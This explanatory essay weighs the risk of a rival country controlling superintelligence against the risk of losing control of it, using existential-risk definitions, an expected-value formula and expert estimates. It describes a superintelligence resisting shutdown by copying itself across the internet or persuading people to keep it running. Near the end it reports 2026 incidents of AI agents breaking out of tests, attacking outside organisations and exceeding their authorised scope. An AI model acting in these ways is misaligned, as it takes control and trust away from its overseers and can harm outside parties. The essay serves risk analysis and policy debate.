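# How existential risk reasoning weighs a rival's superintelligence against loss of control

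## The two outcomes and the terms used to compare them

Debates about advanced artificial intelligence often compare two bad outcomes. In one, a rival builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task) and uses it to rule over others. American writers usually have China in mind. In the other, the people who build superintelligence, whoever they are, lose control of it. The two fears favor opposite policies, because hurrying to beat a rival leaves less time to make the technology safe. The practical question is whether a country or company should accept a higher chance of losing control of superintelligence to stop a rival from having it first.

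In this debate, racing means speeding up one's own AI development to be first, while sacrificing some safety. Restraint means going slower than one could, alone or by agreement, to reduce the risk of losing control.

The comparison entered American politics mostly through people who favored racing China to advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in an essay against AI safety regulation, writing that the greatest risk of AI was that China would use it to win global dominance (quoted in Transformer's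 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). By September 2026 the dispute was about slowing down. President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Brookings policy podcast put the dilemma in its title, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

### Superintelligence, control and advantage

Superintelligence is the step after AGI, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. That step could come quickly. AI systems already help engineers build AI systems, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, progress may keep accelerating in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which would slow their effects. Speed matters to the comparison because a fast transition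 could turn a modest lead into an enormous one before anyone else could respond.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers can fail at this by specifying the wrong goal. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a hypothetical superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Developers can also fail when they specify the right goal, because training rewards a system for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. They may learn which goal the system has only when it meets a situation unlike those it trained on.

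Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. If a system misbehaves and an engineer switches it off, that is only an alignment failure. People may be unable to switch off a superintelligence, because being shut down would frustrate almost any aim it had and it might find ways to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues list several, such as spreading copies of itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running. A system could do this without malice or consciousness. They borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to people who flood an anthill for a hydroelectric project without having anything against ants. Loss of control could lead to human extinction, or to survival in a world where humans no longer decide anything important.

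The definition of alignment doesn't require the developers' goals to be good, so a superintelligence that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned. Rival control is an outcome in which a rival builds superintelligence, keeps it under control and uses it to dominate others. This can happen only if the rival solves the technical problem of alignment, and failing to solve it would mean loss of control. Someone who thinks the problem is close to hopeless therefore has less reason to fear a rival's rule, since the rival would probably fail too.

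A rival with superintelligence would still need a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all opponents, including nuclear-armed ones. Overpowering a nuclear-armed opponent would be hard. A country might do it, for example, by finding and destroying every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report an objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that opponents could thwart such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

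Winning is also different from staying in power. Lock-in means that a political order or set of values has become practically impossible to change. A state could gain a decisive advantage but lose its hold a generation later through a succession crisis or a revolt, which would be conquest without lock-in. The gravest fears about a rival depend on assuming both conquest and lock-in.

### The four outcomes

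Two questions, who builds superintelligence first and whether the builder keeps control of it, give four basic outcomes.

| | Control holds | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side builds it first** | Own side directs superintelligence | Loss of control |
| **Rival builds it first** | Rival directs superintelligence; rival control if it uses it to dominate others | Loss of control |

Losing control of a superintelligence is the same outcome whichever side builds it. A superintelligence that has escaped its developers no longer carries out their intentions, so their nationality is a poor guide to what it will do. Rendall and colleagues make this point in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. An escaped superintelligence could take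 that position instead, above the state that built it and everyone else.

Being first therefore has value only in the left-hand column, where control holds. A country that overtakes its rival moves the world from the bottom row to the top, but gains nothing if control then fails. If haste makes failure more likely, racing also moves some probability from the left column to the right. Supporters of racing and supporters of restraint disagree mostly about the size of these two movements and how much better the top-left cell is than the bottom-left one.

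The grid simplifies the situation. The bottom-left cell covers a wide range of outcomes, since a rival might keep control of its superintelligence without gaining a decisive advantage, or gain one and use it mildly. The top-left cell is not necessarily good either. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. The grid also has no cell for a world in which several countries build superintelligence at about the same time, or in which nobody builds it.

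The four cells also omit war, so a case for racing that relies on them alone leaves out one of the risks. The "triple risk" in the paper's title consists of being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control, and the war could come before anyone has built superintelligence. A race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, and it would make the balance of power harder to judge. A government that saw its opponent approaching a decisive advantage might also attack to prevent it, although the paper treats this as uncertain because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

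### How existential risk came to cover more than extinction

Writers who make this comparison usually describe both outcomes as existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential for a good future. The definition has included this loss of potential from the start.

When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he sorted risks by their scope, meaning how many people they affect, and their intensity, meaning how badly. Existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity. His examples of terminal outcomes include a lifetime prison sentence as well as death for a single person, and permanent enslavement as well as genocide for a whole people. He accordingly defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and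 drastically curtail its potential".

Whether a catastrophe counts as existential depends largely on whether it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as an endurable risk, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would not belong in that category if it never ended.

He then divided existential risks into four classes, which he informally named bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. His 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a more sober list based on technological maturity, which is roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. The two lists correspond closely but not exactly.

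| Name in 2002 | Name in 2013 | What happens | Related scenario from the 2002 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A misguided world government, secured by surveillance or mind control, halts progress |
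| Shriek | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that achieves only a small part of the good that was possible | A flawed superintelligence takes over, or a repressive global regime does |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | Evolutionary competition erodes the things people value |

The two fears overlap in Bostrom's classification. Loss of control is a bang if the faulty superintelligence wipes people out, or a shriek if it merely imposes its faulty goals on the future. Totalitarian rule appears as both a crunch and a shriek. The two are adjacent entries among the shrieks, and the entry for the repressive regime already describes something close to rival control, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and forms a world government with it. Bostrom wrote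 that whether such a government would be an existential catastrophe depended on the group's values.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) made the role of lock-in more explicit. He defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and held that losing this potential means becoming locked into a bad set of futures. These futures are a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and an "unrecoverable dystopia". In such a dystopia, which Ord more bluntly called "a failed world with no way back" in the book's introduction, civilisation is intact but has settled into a terrible form, with little or no value.

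Ord also divided such dystopias into three kinds by who wants them, according to the summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Nobody living in an undesired dystopia wants it, only some of the people in an enforced dystopia want it, and most or all of the people in a desired dystopia want it. Rival control looks most like an enforced dystopia, since the rulers would want it and their subjects would not. It could become a desired dystopia if the rulers used superintelligence to shape what their subjects believe. A loss of control that people survived might be closer to an undesired dystopia, at least counting only the humans.

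People who work on AI risk now ordinarily use "existential risk" in the broad sense. *Existential risk*, a glossary entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, gives "human extinction or permanent global totalitarianism" as its examples. These are very nearly the two outcomes that people compare in the debate over racing.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines whether the broad meaning is coherent. She starts with the narrow alternative, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. And from an impartial point of view, it would be no disaster if humans gave way to successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling. She therefore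 revises the definition to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This still leaves out outcomes she regards as similarly bad, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in miserable conditions. To include them, she considers definitions on which an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

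On that approach, neither a rival's superintelligence nor a loss of control is automatically an existential catastrophe. An unjust foreign regime that left most people with decent lives might well not qualify. Greaves allows in a footnote that even an AI takeover in which humanity died out need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives, though she does not claim that this is likely.

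Nobody living in the first years of a totalitarian takeover could be certain that it would last. If it later collapsed, then on one of the definitions Greaves considers, it would never have been an existential catastrophe. She does not think this makes the concept useless. A risk concerns what might happen, so an action that makes a probably permanent takeover less likely generally reduces existential risk, even if the takeover would in fact have collapsed. Extinction does not raise this problem, because it is certain to be permanent. To call a regime permanent is to predict politics over a very long period, and the people making that prediction have no experience of a government that has superintelligence.

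So lasting rival control can be an existential catastrophe in the full sense that Bostrom and Ord gave the term. But the term only marks a threshold, and one outcome beyond it can be far worse than another. A supporter of racing and a supporter of restraint can both truthfully say that their policy reduces an existential risk, but neither can use the term to show that their policy reduces the larger one.

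## The comparison as an expected-value calculation

To work out which policy reduces the larger risk, a person has to assign a probability and a value to each possible outcome. The standard method is to calculate expected value by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results.

### Building the formula

Comparing the outcomes requires a common scale. Suppose one's own side building superintelligence first and keeping control of it is worth 1, and loss of control is worth 0. The 0 marks one end of the scale and doesn't mean that losing control would be neutral, just as 0°C doesn't mean there is no heat. Only the distances between outcomes affect the comparison.

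Rival control has the value v on this scale. One way to find a person's v is to offer them an imaginary choice between certain rival control and a gamble. If they win, their own side controls a superintelligence, and if they lose, everyone loses control. Someone who would gamble only when the chance of winning was above 70% has a v of 0.7. The more a person dreads rival control, the worse the odds they will accept, and the lower their v.

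Three probabilities complete the formula. Let w be the chance that one's own side builds superintelligence first, p the chance of losing control if it does, and r the chance of losing control if the rival builds it first.

| Outcome | Probability | Outcome weight |
|---|---|---|
| Own side builds first, control holds | w(1 − p) | 1 |
| Own side builds first, control fails | wp | 0 |
| Rival builds first, control holds | (1 − w)(1 − r) | v |
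| Rival builds first, control fails | (1 − w)r | 0 |

The two rows in which control fails add nothing, so:

Expected value = w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − r)v

A policy changes w, p and r. Racing should raise w, but it probably also raises p, and it may raise r if the rival hurries in response. The value v stays the same for both policies because it reflects the judgement of the person comparing them.

The formula separates two complaints about a rival that people often conflate. The rival might be more careless, which makes r greater than p, or it might keep control but use it badly, which makes v low. In the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant reported that people who fear a Chinese victory mostly expect China to make worse use of the future, and don't usually mean that an American victory would make an AI takeover less likely.

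The value of v also depends on whose interests the scale measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, separate the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. An official who counts only American interests might set v very low. To do the same, someone who counts everyone's interests equally needs a reason to think the whole world would do much better under one winner than the other.

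Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use nearly the same formula to ask whether a moratorium could serve a state's self-interest. Their preprint gives a safe win a payoff of 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a loss of control −C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all). C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C puts the payoffs on the 0-to-1 scale without changing which option is best. The rescaled payoff of a safe loss is v = 1 − W/(1 + C). In a winner-takes-all race, v is therefore 0 when C is 0, 0.5 when C is 1, and 0.9 when C is 9. The preprint lets C exceed 1 because losing control could be far worse than living under a rival's supremacy. If C were capped at 1, v could not exceed 0.5 in such a race, however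 bad the modeller thought extinction would be.

### A worked example and the threshold

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Own side builds first (w) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Own side loses control if first (p) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Rival loses control if first (r) | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Total chance that own side directs superintelligence | 0.56 | 0.425 |
| Total chance of rival control | 0.12 | 0.325 |
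| Total chance of loss of control | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Expected value | 0.56 + 0.12v | 0.425 + 0.325v |

Racing is better when 0.56 + 0.12v is greater than 0.425 + 0.325v. This simplifies to 0.135 > 0.205v, so v must be below about 0.66.

The same subtraction gives a threshold for any set of numbers. Write A for the chance that one's own side builds first and keeps control, w(1 − p), and B for the chance that the rival does, (1 − w)(1 − r). Racing is better when:

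v < (A under racing − A under restraint) ÷ (B under restraint − B under racing)

This holds as long as racing makes the rival's safe success less likely, which is the point of racing.

In the example, racing cuts the chance of rival control by 20.5 percentage points, which raises the chance that one's own side succeeds by 13.5 points and the chance of losing control by 7. Racing gains 1 − v on each of the 13.5 points and loses v on each of the 7. So it is a good bet for people who think rival control is almost as bad as losing control, but not for those who think it is almost as good as winning.

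The threshold is sensitive to p. If racing carries a 40% chance of losing control instead of 30%, the threshold falls from 0.66 to 0.27. Once p under racing passes about 47%, racing lowers even the chance that one's own side succeeds safely, and it has the lower expected value for every v of 0 or more.

A 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, made a similar calculation for the United States and China, also with guessed inputs. *An AI race with China can be better than not racing* assigns a value of 0 to extinction and about 1 to superintelligence built by an international consortium. The average value is 0.95 for an American victory in a race and 0.8 for a Chinese one. The chance of an existential catastrophe averages 10% if America wins the race, 20% if China wins it, and 15% if China builds superintelligence without a race. To the author's surprise, racing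 had a higher expected value than not racing.

This is because the post assumes that China is certain to finish first if America doesn't race, and that a hurried America is still safer than an unhurried China. If each side won the race half the time, the total chance of catastrophe would be 15% with or without a race. On the post's averages, racing has the higher expected value if America's chance of winning exceeds about 38%. A commenter objected that races favour contestants who put less effort into alignment. If so, the post's estimate of the chance of catastrophe under a hurried America is too low.

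### How classification can reverse the verdict

Suppose two analysts accept every probability in the worked example but value rival control differently. One counts it as an existential catastrophe equal to losing control, which sets v to 0 and gives racing the higher expected value, 0.56 to 0.425. The other counts only loss of control as a catastrophe, which sets v to 1 and gives restraint the higher expected value, 0.75 to 0.68.

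The reversal is just as sharp when the analysts talk about risk. Although both expect the same things to happen, racing lowers the chance of existential catastrophe from 57.5% to 44% by the broad count but raises it from 25% to 32% by the narrow count.

Analysts sometimes compare the two outcomes this way. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers an American superintelligence from China's perspective. It argues that a misaligned one could disempower both countries, and so would be "no better for China" than a decisive American advantage. If a Chinese planner valued these outcomes equally, v would be 0.

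Counting catastrophes is a safe shortcut only if v is close to one end of the scale. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue more generally that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, and they deny that futures divide so neatly. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the paper, replied that reducing existential risk can be a useful rule of thumb even if the strict principle is false. That may be right for choosing between charities, but it doesn't help with racing, where the choice can depend on whether v is 0.5 or 0.8.

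An outcome can even count as an existential catastrophe and still have a high v. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that humanity, if it survives, will probably achieve only a small fraction of the good that was possible. Suppose a victory by one's own side would lead to 10% of that possible good, a rival's victory to 7%, and loss of control to none. Both victories would lose most of humanity's potential, yet v would be 0.7.

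### Limiting cases

If control always fails, p and r are both 1 and the expected value is 0 for every policy, regardless of who builds first (w) or how bad the rival is (v). Racing and restraint tie, and a person who believes this should put their effort into stopping anyone from building superintelligence. But if control is certain to fail only in a race, restraint wins whenever v is above 0, since it keeps some chance of a controlled outcome.

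If control never fails, the formula simplifies to w + (1 − w)v. In the example, racing is worth 0.8 + 0.2v and restraint 0.5 + 0.5v, so racing is better for any v below 1. Even a mild preference for one's own side is then enough to justify racing, because haste adds no risk of losing control.

A negative v means that rival control is worse than losing control. With v at −1, racing has an expected value of 0.44 in the example, compared with 0.10 for restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues' model excludes this attitude because its payoffs never rank a safe loss below a loss of control.

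However, an official can accept a double-digit risk even when v is positive. Suppose racing guarantees first place, and the rival is certain to take control otherwise. Racing is then better whenever 1 − p is greater than v. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be 80% as good as their own would still accept almost a 20% chance of losing control to avoid it.

If v is negative, a rival's failure to control its superintelligence is better than its success. A person who holds this view should therefore regret improvements in the rival's safety, and would have a reason to withhold alignment research from the rival even if sharing it had no other downside. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably puts v above 0, however harshly they talk about the rival.

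### What the formula leaves out

The calculation should first account for the risk of an earlier war. If x is the chance of a major war under some policy and u is the outcome weight of that war, the policy's expected value becomes xu + (1 − x) times the original formula. In the worked example with v at 0.5, racing has an expected value of 0.62 and restraint about 0.59. If racing brought a 6% chance of a war as bad as losing control, and restraint brought none, restraint would have the higher expected value.

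An agreed pause adds an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, at least for a time. Its weight, m, includes the value of whatever follows the pause. A country that broke the agreement could expect to build first, which would be worth 1 − p, so the pause is better for it when m is greater than 1 − p. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes this comparison with the pause valued at zero. If losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, the pause is better only when p exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The pain of losing the race doesn't enter the calculation, because the rival has stopped too.

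If restraint produces an agreement with probability q, its expected value is qm plus (1 − q) times the original formula. In the earlier LessWrong calculation, a 20% chance of bringing China into a joint consortium was enough to beat racing, but a 10% chance was not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, similarly finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

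If there are several rivals, the calculation needs a separate chance of being first, chance of losing control and v for each. Slowing down might then give the lead to a country that nobody had been worrying about. Roussel and colleagues add that the losers might keep building after someone has won. Keeping control of the first superintelligence would then be enough only if that system could prevent or contain a later one that escaped.

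They also point out that real governments have more than two options, such as continuing development with more attention to safety. Suppose a middle policy gives w = 0.7, p = 0.2 and r = 0.38. Its expected value is 0.56 + 0.186v, which beats racing for every v above 0 and restraint until v reaches about 0.97, so comparing only racing and restraint could miss the best policy.

The formula uses a single value, v, for every case in which the rival keeps control, even though the rival may never dominate anyone. If v is the value of domination, d its probability given that the rival keeps control, and u the value of a milder outcome, then dv + (1 − d)u should replace v in the formula. With v = 0.2 and u = 0.9, the worked example favours restraint if d is below about 35%. Currie (2026) uses postwar Japan as an example of a milder outcome in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's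 thesis. Japan lost the Second World War but had about 77% of America's GDP per person by 1980, and Currie guesses from this that the loser of an AI race would forgo 20–30% of the winner's consumption. This is weak evidence for v, since income leaves out political freedom and the victor in 1945 was a democracy.

*Against racing to AGI* lists dangers other than a rival's superintelligence and loss of control, including a slow handover of power to AI systems that all do what their users want. Each danger would need its own row in the table.

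The inputs also affect one another. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* warns that a bet that looks good in isolation can have a negative expected value once other countries react to it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, as the race assumes, loss of control is also more likely and more severe. If capabilities jump far enough to overpower a nuclear state, safety methods that worked on earlier systems may fail, with very little time to invent new ones. Someone who places a higher value on winning because of this advantage should therefore also raise p.

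### Objections to using expected value

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe estimates of existential risk from AI as speculation passed off as quantification. Existing data help little because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths from today's AI would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but people are worried about systems that don't exist yet. A model's inputs can also differ widely from its author's beliefs. The LessWrong calculation uses 10% as the chance of catastrophe if America wins the race, while a footnote puts the author's own estimate at about 55%.

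*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. This is true of forecasts that can be checked every year or two, but it is less persuasive for p, since nobody can build a record of predicting whether humanity loses control of superintelligence.

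A better defence is that the formula is useful even without reliable inputs. A government that races while refusing to estimate anything is still acting as if v were below some threshold, and the formula shows which combinations of beliefs would justify its choice. Precise estimates hardly matter if racing has the higher expected value under every plausible combination. But if a ten-point change in p reverses the result, as it can in the worked example when v is 0.5, nobody should be confident in either policy.

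Ranking the outcomes instead of assigning them values doesn't avoid the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers of their payoff tables to rely only on the order of the numbers. That works for comparing policies whose overall value someone has already judged. But a ranking of outcomes that puts one's own side's success first, rival control second, and loss of control last is compatible with a v of 0.1 or 0.9, and these values give opposite answers.

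The inputs are also uncertain, and Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which covers estimates spanning several orders of magnitude, that "means are misleading". For a single choice between two policies, though, an even chance that p is 0.1 or 0.5 gives the same expected value as a p of 0.3, provided the other inputs don't vary with p. The spread matters more when deciding whether to wait and learn. If a year of research could show which figure was right, that year might justify giving up a good deal of the lead.

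Expected-value calculations can also lead to extreme conclusions when the stakes are enormous. If extinction would destroy a vast future, v is very close to 1, and even a minute reduction in the probability of extinction may seem to outweigh everything else. With v at 0.999, cutting the chance of rival control by 20 percentage points would not be worth an extra 1-in-5,000 chance of losing control. Supporters of racing can similarly argue that if a rival's tyranny might last for billions of years and be worse than extinction, v is hugely negative, and even a tiny chance of that tyranny seems to justify almost any gamble with control.

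The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, as summarised by Harris (2023), challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the risk is high and stays high, surviving one danger adds less value than it seems, because another would probably cut the future short. Few people in this debate rely on tiny probabilities, however. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, assume a 15% chance of catastrophe when the winner has raced. A government can take a risk that high seriously without counting distant generations.

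Rendall and colleagues argue that with so much at stake, it would be foolish to ignore experts' warnings about losing control, even if one thinks them probably unfounded. An expected-value calculation can accommodate this argument, since a modest probability of a terrible loss still counts heavily. A stricter precautionary rule would ignore averages and choose whichever policy makes the worst outcome least likely. In the worked example, if losing control is the worst outcome, the rule favours restraint, which carries a 25% chance of it, against 32% for racing. If v is negative, rival control is the worst outcome, and the rule favours racing, which cuts the chance of rival control from 32.5% to 12%. Applying the rule therefore still requires knowing whether v is above or below 0, though not how large it is.

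Irreversibility does not automatically favour restraint either. A country that goes slowly can usually speed up later, whereas nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped. But the slower country may be unable to catch up, and a locked-in regime would also be permanent. If the regime might collapse after a generation, the calculation can use a higher v.

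## How likely loss of control is, and how racing changes it

To use the formula, a person needs at least two estimates of p, the chance of losing control if their own side builds first. One estimate assumes that their side races, and the other assumes restraint. Researchers have published many estimates of the danger from AI, but almost never in such pairs.

### What researchers have estimated

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked how likely it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before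 and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some people gave very high answers. Other respondents were randomly assigned different wordings, including one limited to the next hundred years. The median for each wording was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across all the wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks it heard too little from people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it used to find researchers.

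Individual estimates drew more attention in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same post, which Smith (2026) quotes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often quoted as putting the risk at 10 to 20%, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

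*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a higher estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### Why the estimates are hard to compare

Several of these figures are close to 10%, but they refer to different outcomes. Hubinger and Hinton meant everyone dying. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and it didn't specify how the disaster would happen. A plague that terrorists designed with an obedient AI system would count in the survey, although nobody would have lost control of the AI. An escaped superintelligence that left people alive but powerless would count in the survey but not in Hubinger's estimate.

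People who doubt that AI could kill everyone may still fear losing control of it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, gives one reason for doubting extinction in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, and expects most attempts to fail. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who warned specifically of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano called the risk "meaningful" but didn't put a number on it.

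Forecasts of AI "catastrophe" can include outcomes much smaller than extinction. In an MIT study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the study's threshold for catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. The article also cites an older forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

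The time limits also differ. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% must put the chance over all time at least that high, but a survey respondent who gives 10% with no time limit might think the next decade is nearly safe.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median of about 50% on a version of the AI Impacts question, a result that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes partly to who chose to attend. Surveys of AI researchers may instead overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

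None of these figures can be used directly as p in the formula, because p is the chance of losing control if someone builds superintelligence. A person who sees a 10% chance of losing control, but only a 60% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the period they have in mind, must put p at about 17%.

Most of the figures also average over futures with and without a race. Someone who thinks both futures are equally likely and puts the overall risk at 10% might mean 11% with racing and 9% with restraint, or 15% and 5%. If the chances of finishing first are the same as in the earlier example, 80% with racing and 50% with restraint, and both countries are equally likely to lose control, then racing has the higher expected value for anyone whose v is below about 0.93 in the first case and about 0.67 in the second. Two people could therefore give the same answer to a survey and have good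 reason to support opposite policies.

### An early attempt to put both risks on one scale

In 2023 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about AI risk. One entry used a scenario model to compare loss of control with every other kind of AI catastrophe. It assumed someone would develop AGI by 2070 and estimated a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control and a 12% chance of one from AI of any kind.

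The calculation started with two Metaculus forecasts, a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100 and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The entrants divided this by 65%, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, and got a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

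They then sorted the possible catastrophes into 16 scenarios, which differed in how intense the competition was, how quickly AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the systems were aligned. For each scenario, the entrants guessed how often loss of control would be the cause and how often humanity would never recover. By their guesses, 22% of AI catastrophes would be unrecoverable losses of control, and 23% would be unrecoverable catastrophes of other kinds. Multiplying each by 26% gives about 6%, and together they make up the 12%.

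The model was useful because people had to assign probabilities to both kinds of danger under the same assumptions. But the half without loss of control consisted largely of disasters that AI had made worse, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of rival control. The starting forecasts also counted only catastrophes with mass deaths, so they left out any loss of control that people survive.

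The model also provides little information about racing, even though competition is one of its variables, because every scenario assumes that a catastrophe happens. Based on the entrants' figures, AI systems are misaligned in about 69% of catastrophes under intense competition and 57% under mild competition. These percentages show how competition changes the mix of catastrophes, but not how many more it causes.

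Its inputs are now out of date. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the latest available to the entrants, researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2059. Portfolio reports that by December 2024 it was 2042, so AGI by 2070 is now a much safer assumption. Raising the entrants' 65% to 90% and changing nothing else would lower their estimate for loss of control to about 4%, since the same 17% would be spread over more futures with AGI. Faster progress would be a strange reason to lower the estimate, so the only sound update would be to ask for all the inputs again.

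Researchers in 2023 also had less evidence of how AI agents behave when they work with little supervision. In 2026, agents broke out of tests and attacked outside organisations. These incidents show that current systems will sometimes exceed their authorised scope to get a better result, and that their developers may not notice in time. The incidents don't show that a superintelligence would try to take power, or how likely people would be to stop it.

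### How racing could raise the risk

The worked example simply assumed that racing raises p. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall and colleagues explain how it could.

The most obvious problem with racing is that it leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. They will have learned less from the earlier systems by the time the dangerous ones arrive.

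Supporters of racing can reply, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, that slowing down AI would also slow down safety research, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that an early delay would help much, but it doesn't favour rushing at the end. If advanced systems make safety research productive, the most valuable months are those in which researchers have very capable systems they can still control, and a race leaves fewer of those months.

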